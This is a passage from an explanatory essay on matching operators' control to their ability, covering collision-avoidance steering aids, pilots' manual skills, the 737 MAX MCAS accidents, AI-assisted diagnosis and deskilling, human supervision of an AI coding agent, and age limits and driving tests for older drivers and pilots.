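| Unsafe lane change | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The students rated the warning and the automatic action about equally effective in both situations. Their acceptability ratings for the two differed significantly only for the lane change, where Inagaki and Itoh concluded that the warning was better.

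It's not clear that the students were objecting to a loss of authority. Hard protection did no better than the warning in the lane changes, so they gave up control of the steering and got no extra safety. The difference between one collision and three is too small to show that hard protection did worse. Under the probability model, a computer that makes no mistakes and always carries out its decisions should have prevented every collision, but three still happened, and Inagaki and Itoh don't explain why.

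Another possibility is that the students disliked being surprised. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, compared the same three kinds of help and found that drivers accepted action started by the machine as long as it couldn't surprise them. A driver who sees the car ahead braking can easily understand why their own car is slowing down, but is likely to be surprised if the car doesn't respond to the steering wheel and gives no explanation. If surprise was the problem, announcing the intervention as it happens, as in level 6.5 automation, might make hard protection more acceptable.

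Later results also suggest that drivers do not generally dislike being blocked. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared a warning, soft protection and hard protection in a simulator. Drivers found hard protection as acceptable as the other two, and it prevented more collisions than soft protection.

### Hard or soft protection?

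Inagaki and Sheridan favour combining the two kinds of authority through soft protection, in which the machine can intervene without permission but the driver can take control back. They suggest that a similar arrangement might also deal with mistaken automatic braking. Letting the driver take control back also comes closer to satisfying the legal duty to keep control of a vehicle.

Soft protection works only if drivers accept the machine's intervention when it's right and override it when it's wrong. Drivers who always accept it get the same result as with hard protection, including its mistakes, and drivers who always override it get no protection. A skilled, alert driver is more likely to choose correctly than a confused one, though even a skilled driver can't judge a danger they can't see.

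Itoh describes a simulator experiment in which this judgement went wrong. Across four traffic situations, drivers crashed in 18 of 40 runs without help, 4 of 40 with a warning and 2 of 40 with soft protection. In one situation, every driver crashed without help and four in ten crashed despite the warning, but none crashed with soft protection, so stiffening the wheel can prevent crashes that a warning does not. In another, a driver felt the wheel resist and apparently thought the car was reacting to a distant vehicle in the mirror, when the danger was a second vehicle in the blind spot. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) likewise concluded in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* that faulty reasoning under uncertainty can undo soft protection.

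Hard protection would have stopped that driver, but it has its own weakness. Alzamili (2020), in *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, gave 24 drivers soft protection and another 24 hard protection, and tested them in situations the systems could handle and others they couldn't.

| Situation | Type of collision | Soft protection | Hard protection |
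|---|---|---|---|
| Within the system's limits | With a vehicle in the next lane | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Within the system's limits | With the car ahead | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Outside the system's limits | With a vehicle in the next lane | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Outside the system's limits | With the car ahead | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

Drivers' preferences followed the same pattern. They accepted hard protection more readily when the system could handle the danger, and soft protection more readily when it couldn't.

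One of the situations outside the system's limits shows a gap in the probability model. A driver began to overtake, and the system correctly detected a motorcycle in the blind spot. The car ahead then stopped suddenly, which the system couldn't detect. Braking alone was almost certain to be too late, so the driver needed to steer, but hard protection had blocked the steering. Blocking the driver was dangerous even though the alarm was correct. A model that sorts traffic into "safe" and "unsafe" for a single manoeuvre can't represent two dangers that call for opposite responses, and neither can the expected-loss rule.

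Alzamili then tested a system that chose between the two kinds of protection. If the driver could see at least part of the other vehicle, or could see it approaching in the mirror, the system made the wheel harder to turn. If the vehicle was entirely in the blind spot, the system took over the steering. This makes sense, because a driver who can't see the danger has no good reason to overrule the machine. In a comparison of four groups of ten drivers, trust and acceptance were higher with this system than with soft or hard protection alone.

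How well such a system works also depends on whether drivers understand it. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, tested a similar design on 42 drivers over a month. Each stage of the experiment included 168 dangerous overtaking manoeuvres. They counted a crash whenever the vehicles came within a second of colliding.

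| Stage | Crashes |
|---|---|
| No help | 77 of 168 |
| System, with a two-page guide | 26 of 168 |
| System, after training with an illustrated manual | 8 of 168 |
| System, after practical training | 0 of 168 |

All the drivers went through the stages in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the system and the simulator. But the system's design didn't change between the second stage and the fourth, so the last 26 crashes disappeared because the drivers responded to the system differently.

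## How much does training change what an operator can safely control?

The drivers in Muslim and Itoh's study already knew how to steer, but their remaining crashes fell from 26 to zero after they had learned how the protection system behaved and practised using it. Training can therefore give an operator knowledge of the automation and practice in taking over from it, as well as the skill to do the task manually. An operator can have much of one and little of another, and long use of automation doesn't weaken them all equally.

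### Flying without the automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away their automation piece by piece. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. A 1971 experiment gave some idea of what to expect, because pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills, such as scanning instruments and moving the controls, but became much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

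Casner and colleagues found a similar split in 16 pilots who had never stopped flying. With both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) off, the pilots strayed off course on only one of 48 course assignments while arriving at the airport. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way.

The pilots did much worse without the flight management computer, which normally follows a stored route. Four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the approach. Only one completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all could still work the old radio navigation equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

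The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the usual failure warnings. All 16 pilots remarked on the faulty altimeter, but five never checked it against the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off, and half the group set it off at least four times.

Billings's case for pilot authority relies on pilots to deal with unexpected failures, and these results cast some doubt on their ability to do so. The pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many had trouble working out what to do. Casner and colleagues hadn't tested the same pilots earlier, though, so some of the pilots may never have been good at working this out.

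Hand-eye skill can also decline without practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings and use automation heavily, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total flying experience. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

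These studies' results may differ partly because they measured errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, while *Flying the Needles* scored deviations from the approach path. A pilot can become less precise for years before straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. The finding about recent practice is probably more useful for deciding how much control to give a pilot, because a captain can have 18,000 logged hours but very little recent manual flying.

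About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, and 7% of the time when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills by actively following what the automation does. But weaker pilots may also find it harder to concentrate, and a correlation among 16 people can't show which explanation is right.

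### Knowing what the automation will do

Some adaptive cruise control systems work at low speeds. When the sensor stops detecting the car ahead, these systems can either stay active or go into standby, depending on their design. Inagaki finds it hard to say which is better. Drivers can manage either design if they know which one the car has, but a driver who learned on one and then borrows a car with the other will expect the wrong response.

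In 2002, Inagaki and Kunioka tested drivers in a simulator that displayed nothing about the state of the cruise control, so the drivers had to rely on their own understanding of the system. Even after training or experience, some lost track of what it was doing and were surprised by its behaviour. Inagaki attributes this to too much trust, too little trust, and beliefs that were slow to change. The missing display made the test harder than driving a real car, but the result is a reason to doubt that a lesson at the dealership could replace a good display.

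Drivers may also overestimate how well they pay attention. "We're terrible at paying attention — and we think we're awesome at it," the psychologist Steve Casner told Axios in *Drivers don't understand their cars' automated technology*. He proposes teaching drivers the general principles of automation, including its limits and its effect on their attention, because the details differ between carmakers.

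General knowledge may not be enough to catch a particular mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested physicians who had completed a course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the course lasted 20 hours, and 44 physicians then worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT. About 70% did. Those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version did not.

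The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped. But a physician who knows that chatbots make mistakes still needs medical knowledge to recognise which suggestions are wrong.

### Practice in taking over

Muslim and Itoh tested drivers in situations the drivers had already practised, but practice may transfer poorly to a failure the operator has never met. Seven of the 16 pilots tested by Casner and colleagues said their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, yet these seven handled the three instrument failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those instead of how to diagnose a strange one. With so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from training. Soon afterwards, a real accident showed how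 badly an unfamiliar failure can end.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS to make it handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without input from the crew. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing raised the limit on each stabiliser movement by MCAS from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

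The crews could not approve what MCAS did, but they could stop it with two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement, correct it and use the switches if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had checked this in a simulator by triggering the movement alone. The tests left out the sensor fault, which in the accidents also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' instruments disagree. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

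Pilots who had flown the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course with no time in a simulator. Neither the course nor the flight manual explained MCAS. Pilots had final authority over a system that most of them didn't know existed, so they had far more authority than they were able to use.

It is harder to say whether better training would have saved the aircraft. The day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They used the cut-off switches and landed safely, so the fault was survivable even for pilots who had never heard of MCAS. After the crash, Boeing told pilots to use the switches. The Ethiopian crew did so, but their aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's wheel by hand. When they restored the electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

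The Ethiopian crew therefore had the knowledge the first crew had lacked, but it wasn't enough. David Friedman, a former acting head of the US road safety regulator, told Axios in 2019 that training "can't compensate for a poorly designed automation system". When the US aviation regulator let the MAX fly again in 2020, it required both simulator training and a redesign. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up.

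### Wrong advice and right advice

AI in medicine mostly gives advice, and the doctor makes the final decision. That protects the patient only if the doctor can tell good advice from bad. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes an earlier experiment in Cologne in which wrong AI suggestions most easily misled inexperienced readers of mammograms.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between beginners and more advanced trainees. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Half were early in their training, and the other half were in their last years and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

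| Residents | Correct decisions with right AI estimate | Correct decisions with wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early-stage, malignant cases | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced, malignant cases | 88.0% | 96.0% |

A falsely reassuring estimate roughly halved a beginner's chance of making the right decision about what to do next for a cancer, such as whether to order a biopsy. Advanced residents also trusted the wrong estimates less, with a median confidence of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among beginners.

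Real mistakes may be harder to spot than those in the experiment, where the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points and the residents read written descriptions instead of images. The groups also differed in both years and specialist training, so the experiment can't show which of these protected the advanced residents.

Experts can also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI's advice was correct. Non-experts were more likely to use correct advice to fix their own mistakes. A hospital that gives specialists the final decision because they rarely follow bad advice also has to accept this risk.

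Colonoscopy offers more evidence on who gains from AI. The software marks possible polyps on the screen during real examinations. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. With AI, the seven inexperienced endoscopists raised the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm from 31.9% to 39.5%. The six experienced endoscopists went from 28.3% to 26.7%, which is not a significant change. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* found a similar pattern at one centre. Trainees found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 51.5% of examinations with AI and 27.2% without, while experienced colleagues made no significant gain. The trainees' figure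 with AI comes from only 33 examinations.

Years of experience are still a poor guide to ability. The inexperienced Norwegians found polyps more often than the experienced ones even before they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the inexperienced group may have looked more carefully or overestimated the polyps' size. The two groups also saw somewhat different patients. In the pneumothorax study, AI raised emergency specialists' performance on subtle cases of collapsed lung by 42.6 percentage points. Emergency specialists may get less practice at reading subtle images than the word "specialist" suggests.

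### Detection after the AI is switched off

Using AI every day may also affect how well doctors work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years in practice, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

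Three months is a very short time for a skill built over 28 years to fade, so it's reasonable to look for other explanations for the fall in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation and other changes over time could still explain it. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

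Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss in Norway. The six experienced endoscopists detected polyps in 28.3% of examinations before they had ever used the AI and in 27.2% after it was taken away. Three of them got worse and three improved. The trial can't rule out a real decline, because the lower end of its statistical range is a fall of roughly five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish result.

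The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. They cite an earlier finding that endoscopists' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking polyps. If that habit carries over to days without AI, the Polish endoscopists may have kept their skill but searched less widely, which would still be bad for patients seen on those days.

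### People who supervise software agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, its AI agent that carries out long tasks for software developers by editing files and running commands. At the time, users had to approve each action by default. New users turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

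Anthropic reads this as a change of method. Beginners approve each step beforehand, while experienced users give up that approval and rely on stopping the agent when something looks wrong. This is sensible if they are watching, and their higher interruption rate suggests that some are. But even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The figures can't show how many of those turns they were watching, or whether they interrupted at the right moments.

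Users may not lose much if they stop approving individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to act. Most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support a product that replaces most of these approvals with an automated check. Even so, the drop within a session suggests that repeating an approval doesn't make people better at it. Users take other decisions more seriously, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes.

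Knowledge of the task seems to matter more than a career in programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. Claude used the transcripts to rate each user's expertise at the task in that session.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions set off by each instruction | About 5 | About 12 |
| Troubled sessions that still ended in verified success | 4% | 15% |

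Novices reached verified success in 15% of all their sessions, and users with at least intermediate expertise in 28% to 33%. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so an operator may need a working grasp of the task more than mastery of it. People in software jobs did only slightly better than everyone else. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same conversation, so a user may have looked more expert because the session went smoothly.

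### Less control, less practice

The rule that authority should not exceed ability does not account for the effect of authority on ability. When a machine takes over part of a task, the operator practises that part less and gets worse at it. Designers then have more reason to automate more of the task, and the operator practises even less. Each step can satisfy the rule, yet the operator may end up unable to do the job when the machine fails.

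How far this goes depends on how quickly the skill fades. Suppose that skill s runs from 0 to 1, and the operator does a share h of the task by hand. Each month the operator forgets a fraction f of their skill, while practice restores a fraction gh of what they lack. Skill settles where the two balance:

s = gh / (gh + f)

Let g be 0.5. If a skill fades slowly, with f at 0.01, doing a tenth of the work by hand keeps the skill at 0.83. If it fades ten times as fast, the same practice keeps it at only 0.33, and the operator would have to do all the work by hand to reach 0.83. These invented numbers illustrate why one practice schedule can't suit both steering an aircraft and diagnosing a failed instrument.

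One obvious remedy is to schedule manual practice. *Flying the Needles* supports this, since recent practice was the better predictor of how well pilots flew, and it recommends giving long-haul crews extra training or letting them alternate with short-haul flying. Pilots who choose their own practice tend to work on the skills that need it least. Of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues tested, 11 sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but none practised navigating without the computer, the task on which they made their serious mistakes. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice at navigation and diagnosis, and think cheap computer-based simulators could provide some of it.

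Airlines can also discourage practice without meaning to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. Most respondents thought simulator training alone was not enough. An airline that wants its pilots to practise on real flights therefore has to tolerate some less precise flying.

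The Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason to doubt that regular manual work is enough to maintain skill. After the centres introduced AI, their endoscopists still did about 47% of the examinations in the study without it, but their detection rate in those examinations fell. Few airlines or hospitals would schedule that much manual practice. If AI caused the fall, the endoscopists needed something besides repetition, perhaps feedback on what they had missed.

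Practising without assistance also puts patients at risk, especially when the operator is a beginner. Experienced endoscopists in Norway found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would lose little if it were switched off for a day. Inexperienced endoscopists most need the practice, but the share of patients in whom they found polyps was 7.6 percentage points lower without AI. A hospital could withdraw the AI gradually as a trainee improves, but someone would have to check the unassisted examinations for missed polyps in the meantime.

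## Should older operators have less control, and who should be limited?

Practice can restore a skill that has faded through disuse, but it can do much less for eyesight or reactions that have declined with age. If operators' control should not exceed their ability, this seems to be a reason to give older operators less control. However, people of the same age differ so much that a rule based on age alone will restrict many fit operators and miss some unfit ones.

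### What declines with age

Older people find it harder to see things that barely stand out from their background, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. An ordinary eye chart measures sharpness of vision rather than this ability, which is called *contrast sensitivity*. *Contrast sensitivity throughout adulthood* (Owsley, Sekuler and Siemsen, 1983) reports tests of 91 people aged 19 to 87. Sensitivity to coarse patterns held steady throughout adulthood, but sensitivity to finer ones began to fall between the ages of about 40 and 50. Less light also reaches the retina, at the back of the eye, as people age. The vision scientist Robert Weale estimated in the 1960s that the retina receives about a third as much light at 60 as at 20.

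The *useful field of view* is the area from which someone can take in information at a glance, without moving their eyes or head. In *Visual processing impairment and risk of motor vehicle crash among older adults*, Owsley, Ball and colleagues (1998) followed 294 drivers aged 55 to 87 for three years. Drivers whose useful field of view was impaired by at least 40% were 2.2 times as likely to crash as the others.

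Reactions also slow with age, though some start slowing earlier than others. In *Age and sex differences in reaction time in adulthood*, Der and Deary (2006) analysed the reaction times of more than 7,000 British adults. Simple reaction time, measured with one signal and one response, hardly changed until about 50. Choice reaction time, measured by having people pick the right response from several, rose throughout adulthood. Drivers in an emergency usually have to make a choice, at least between braking and steering.

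Verhaeghen and Salthouse (1997) combined 91 studies in *Meta-analyses of age–cognition relations in adulthood* and found a correlation of −0.52 between age and how fast people process information. That is a strong correlation by the standards of psychology, but age still accounts for only about 27% of the differences in speed between adults.

For a rough estimate of what this implies for individuals, suppose that ages are spread evenly from 18 to 80, that speed falls steadily with age, and that people of any one age vary by the same amount. The average 80-year-old is then about one standard deviation slower than the average 45-year-old, but people of the same age differ by nearly as much (a standard deviation of 0.85). A random 80-year-old would therefore be faster than a random 45-year-old about one time in five.

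Doctors can also reverse some of the decline. *Impact of cataract surgery on motor vehicle crash involvement by older adults* (Owsley, McGwin and colleagues, 2002) found that patients who had the surgery later crashed about half as often as patients who didn't. The patients weren't assigned to surgery at random, so those who had it may have differed in other ways. But it would be odd to restrict a driver permanently because of a cataract that a surgeon could remove.

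### Taking over from the car

*The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control in highly automated driving* (Körber, Gold and colleagues, 2016) found that older drivers in a simulator responded as quickly as younger ones and dealt with the danger just as well, even though slower choice reactions ought to make it harder to look up, work out what is happening and decide what to do. The study compared 36 drivers aged 60 or over with 36 aged 28 or under. The older drivers braked more often and harder, which left them a bigger safety margin. Heavier traffic and a phone conversation made takeovers worse by the same amount in both groups.

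*Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles in adverse weather conditions* (Li, Blythe and colleagues, 2018) did find that, among 76 drivers, the older ones took longer to respond and decide. The results may conflict because rain, snow and fog reduce contrast, and older people already have more trouble seeing when contrast is low. Alternatively, the older drivers in the first experiment may have gained enough time by braking hard to make up for any slowness, in which case older drivers may cope well as long as there is room to brake.

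In both experiments, "old" meant anyone over 60, and people who volunteer for a driving simulator are probably healthier than average, so the results can't show much about a driver of 82.

Older drivers seem to be slower to correct the mistake of pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. *Age-related differences in correction behavior for unintended acceleration* reports that even neurologically healthy older adults were slower to do so in a laboratory pedal task. Nobody yet knows how closely the task matches what drivers do when a real car suddenly surges forward.

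### Does experience make up for ageing?

Pilots are a good group to study because their expertise is measurable and they are tested regularly. Taylor, Kennedy and colleagues (2007), in *Pilot age and expertise predict flight simulator performance*, tested 118 private and professional pilots aged 40 to 69 once a year for three years. Older pilots performed worse than younger ones at the start. But pilots with higher qualifications performed better at every age and declined less over the three years, especially at carrying out instructions from air traffic control.

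The older pilots' overall scores also fell less than the younger pilots', mainly because the older pilots improved more at avoiding other aircraft. They had more room to improve in the simulator, and three years isn't long enough to separate ageing from practice at the test, so these results don't show that ageing slows down in the sixties.

In *Age, flight experience, and risk of crash involvement in a cohort of professional pilots* (2003), Guohua Li and colleagues followed 3,306 commuter and air taxi pilots, aged 45 to 54 at the start, for up to ten years. The pilots' crash risk stayed about the same as they moved from their late forties to their late fifties. Pilots with 5,000 to 9,999 flight hours had less than half the risk of pilots with fewer hours.

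These results suggest that expertise can offset much of the decline up to about age 60. They are weaker evidence about later ages, partly because pilots whose health fails lose their medical certificates and drop out of the data. They also don't transfer easily to drivers, because an 80-year-old driver may have sixty years of experience but no regular checks to reveal bad habits.

### How dangerous are older drivers?

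Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world. Its Cabinet Office's 2026 white paper on traffic safety gives fatal crashes per 100,000 licence holders, by the age of the driver most at fault.

| Age | Fatal crashes per 100,000 licence holders, 2025 |
|---|---|
| 16–19 | 9.4 |
| 20–29 | 3.1 |
| 30–39 | 1.8 |
| 40–49 | 1.8 |
| 50–59 | 2.6 |
| 60–69 | 2.7 |
| 70–79 | 3.5 |
| 80 and over | 6.4 |

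Drivers in their seventies have only a slightly higher rate than drivers in their twenties. The rate rises clearly after 80 but is still lower than the rate for teenagers.

Some of that increase reflects older drivers' frailty rather than bad driving. Among people killed or injured on Japan's roads in 2025, 3.63% of those aged 75 or over died, compared with 0.39% of those under 65. The same mistake is therefore more likely to be counted as a fatal crash when the driver is old.

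In 2021, people aged 65 or over were 24% of Japan's drivers and caused 24% of all its collisions, according to *Revisiting Older Drivers' Risks of At-fault Motor Vehicle Collisions in Japan*. Older people drive less, so their risk on each journey could still be higher. But *The Risk of Functional Limitations After Driving Cessation Among Older Japanese Adults* reports that older drivers cause fewer collisions per kilometre than younger drivers, although their rate rises gradually with age.

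One reason may be that many older drivers already limit themselves by driving less or avoiding difficult conditions. This resembles adaptable automation and has the same weakness, because it relies on people noticing that they have got worse. Any official limit has to improve on what older drivers already do.

### A fixed age

The simplest limit is a fixed maximum age. Under ICAO's rules, airline pilots on international flights must stop at 65. According to a working paper published by ICAO (2022), the first international limit, set in 1919, was 45. ICAO kept that limit when it began work in 1947. In 1963 it recommended 60 for captains, which became a standard in 1978, and since November 2006 the limit has been 65 for both pilots. According to another working paper published by ICAO (2024), age is an "easy proxy indicator of fitness".

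The limit of 65 applies to pilots who fly with another pilot. ICAO sets it at 60 for commercial pilots who fly alone. The difference makes sense if the main worry is that a pilot will collapse at the controls, because a second pilot can take over. An older pilot's authority therefore already depends on having backup, which raises the question of whether a machine that could land the aircraft safely should count as backup too.

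In 2025 the airlines' trade association, IATA, asked ICAO's Assembly to raise the pilots' age limit to 67. IATA argued that the 2006 increase had caused no rise in problems, and that Australia, Canada and New Zealand had no upper limit, as Skores reported in *International Organization rejects increasing mandatory commercial pilot retirement age*. FLYING's *What Different Nations Are Saying About Raising Pilot Retirement Age* records that New Zealand and Japan supported the change, Japan on condition that countries added safeguards such as extra medical exams. India, China and the international pilots' federation wanted more evidence first, and Colombia was concerned about slower reactions in crowded airspace.

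ICAO rejected the proposal but supported collecting more data, and its Assembly next meets in 2028. The US Congress rejected the same increase in 2024. A new bill to raise the American limit to 67 was before Congress in August 2026 (Business Jet Traveler, *Does a Pilot's Age Matter?*, 2026). In September 2026, most countries still barred airline pilots over 65 (airliners.de, *Pilotengewerkschaft bringt Trumps ICAO-Kandidaten Anderson zu Fall* ["Pilots' union brings down Trump's ICAO candidate Anderson"], 2026).

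Both sides have very little evidence. ICAO (2025) surveyed its 193 member states about their pilot age limits, and only 70 replied. Many had no usable figures on how often pilots become incapacitated in flight, and some authorities don't share accident reports with their own medical departments. ICAO concluded that the data were too limited to support an informed decision in either direction.

A fixed age limit also prevents anyone from collecting the evidence needed to test it. If every airline pilot stops at 65, there are no 66-year-old airline pilots to study, and ICAO has no information about pilots' health after they retire.

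American business pilots have no legal age limit, so their accidents offer some evidence about older pilots. Business Jet Traveler searched US reports from 1987 to 2023 for business aircraft accidents in which the only pilot had become incapacitated. It found 18 cases, with pilots aged from 30 to 79, and reported no link with age. Five of the pilots were 68 or over, but the magazine acknowledges that nobody knows how many business pilots are that old. Five cases out of 18 would be a very bad record if only one in twenty were, but a good one if a third were.

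Several countries told ICAO that they worried more about slower thinking and reactions than about physical disease, and that training and operational checks could detect such problems. Airline pilots already take these checks, so an individual test could replace an age limit as a way to judge skill. ICAO plans to move gradually towards standards based on risk and performance. But a simulator check measures how well a pilot flies that day, not whether the pilot will have a stroke next month, which age helps to predict. A fixed age limit is therefore easier to defend as a precaution against sudden illness than as a measure of skill.

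### A test

Japan has no maximum age for drivers and relies on tests instead. *高齢運転者対策について* ("Measures for Older Drivers"), a set of slides from the National Police Agency, describes how the system has grown. Drivers aged 70 or over take a lesson when they renew their licence. Since 2009, those aged 75 or over have also taken a short memory and orientation test. Anyone whose result suggests dementia must see a doctor, and can lose the licence if the doctor confirms it. In 2023, about 2.74 million people took this test, and 59,639 (2.2%) had results that suggested dementia.

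Since 2022, drivers aged 75 or over who have committed certain violations in the previous three years, such as speeding or running a red light, must also pass a practical skills test. They drive round a closed course for about ten minutes, lose points for mistakes, and need 70 out of 100 to pass. In one exercise, they drive up onto a low step and then move straight from the accelerator to the brake.

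Jiji Press' *Japan to Review Elderly Driving Test after Higher Accident Rate* (2026) describes a police follow-up, published in June 2026, of elderly drivers who had committed certain traffic violations and passed the driving test in the summer of 2023. The police compared them with drivers of the same ages who had no such violations and had only taken the lesson.

| Group | Drivers | Accidents in two years | Accidents per 1,000 drivers |
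|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the skills test | 5,270 | 83 | 15.7 |
| Not required to take it | 8,233 | 47 | 5.7 |

The drivers who had passed the test had accidents at 2.8 times the rate of the others. Among drivers aged 75 to 79, the rate was 4.5 times as high for those who had passed. The police took this as a sign that the test might not be working.

That doesn't follow from the ratio alone. The police test only people with recent violations, and people who run red lights tend to have more accidents even without a test. A ratio of 2.8 would be a success if the tested drivers would otherwise have had four times as many accidents, but if they would have had 2.8 times as many anyway, the test did nothing for those who passed. A better comparison would be with drivers who had the same kinds of violations before 2022, when there was no test.

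The ratio also leaves out the people whom the test took off the road. In 2025, 165,756 drivers were subject to the test and 145,935 passed, according to the National Police Agency's own evaluation, published in August 2026. Jiji Press reports that 156,513 took it. Roughly 10,600 drivers therefore took the test without passing, and about 9,200 never took it. Some of those who never took it may have died or been too ill to drive, but others probably gave up their licence because they expected to fail. The follow-up doesn't include any accidents that these roughly 20,000 people would have had.

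The follow-up does show that passing the test isn't much reassurance. The most common cause of accidents was failing to look properly ahead or to the sides. These accidents were associated with the faults that lose the most points in the test, such as not stopping at a stop sign. This suggests that the test covers some of the right things but too many people pass it.

### The changes announced in September 2026

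The police announced in September 2026 that they would make the test harder, probably from 2027. Jiji Press' *Japan to Toughen Skill Test for Elderly Drivers with Records* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Japan to toughen skills test for elderly drivers* (2026) give the new penalties.

| Fault | Points lost now | Points lost under the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a stop line and entering the crossing road | 20 | 40 |
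| Failing to look for traffic | 0 | 10 |
| Failing to reverse, stop and turn the car round | Not tested | 20 |

A driver can lose at most 30 points and still pass, so one who enters the crossing road at a stop sign will fail for that alone. The new manoeuvre makes the driver use both pedals, steer and look around in quick succession, which is when people are likely to confuse the pedals. The expert panel also considered an S-shaped bend and a zigzag course, but left them out because longer tests would burden the test centres and some members feared that far fewer people would pass.

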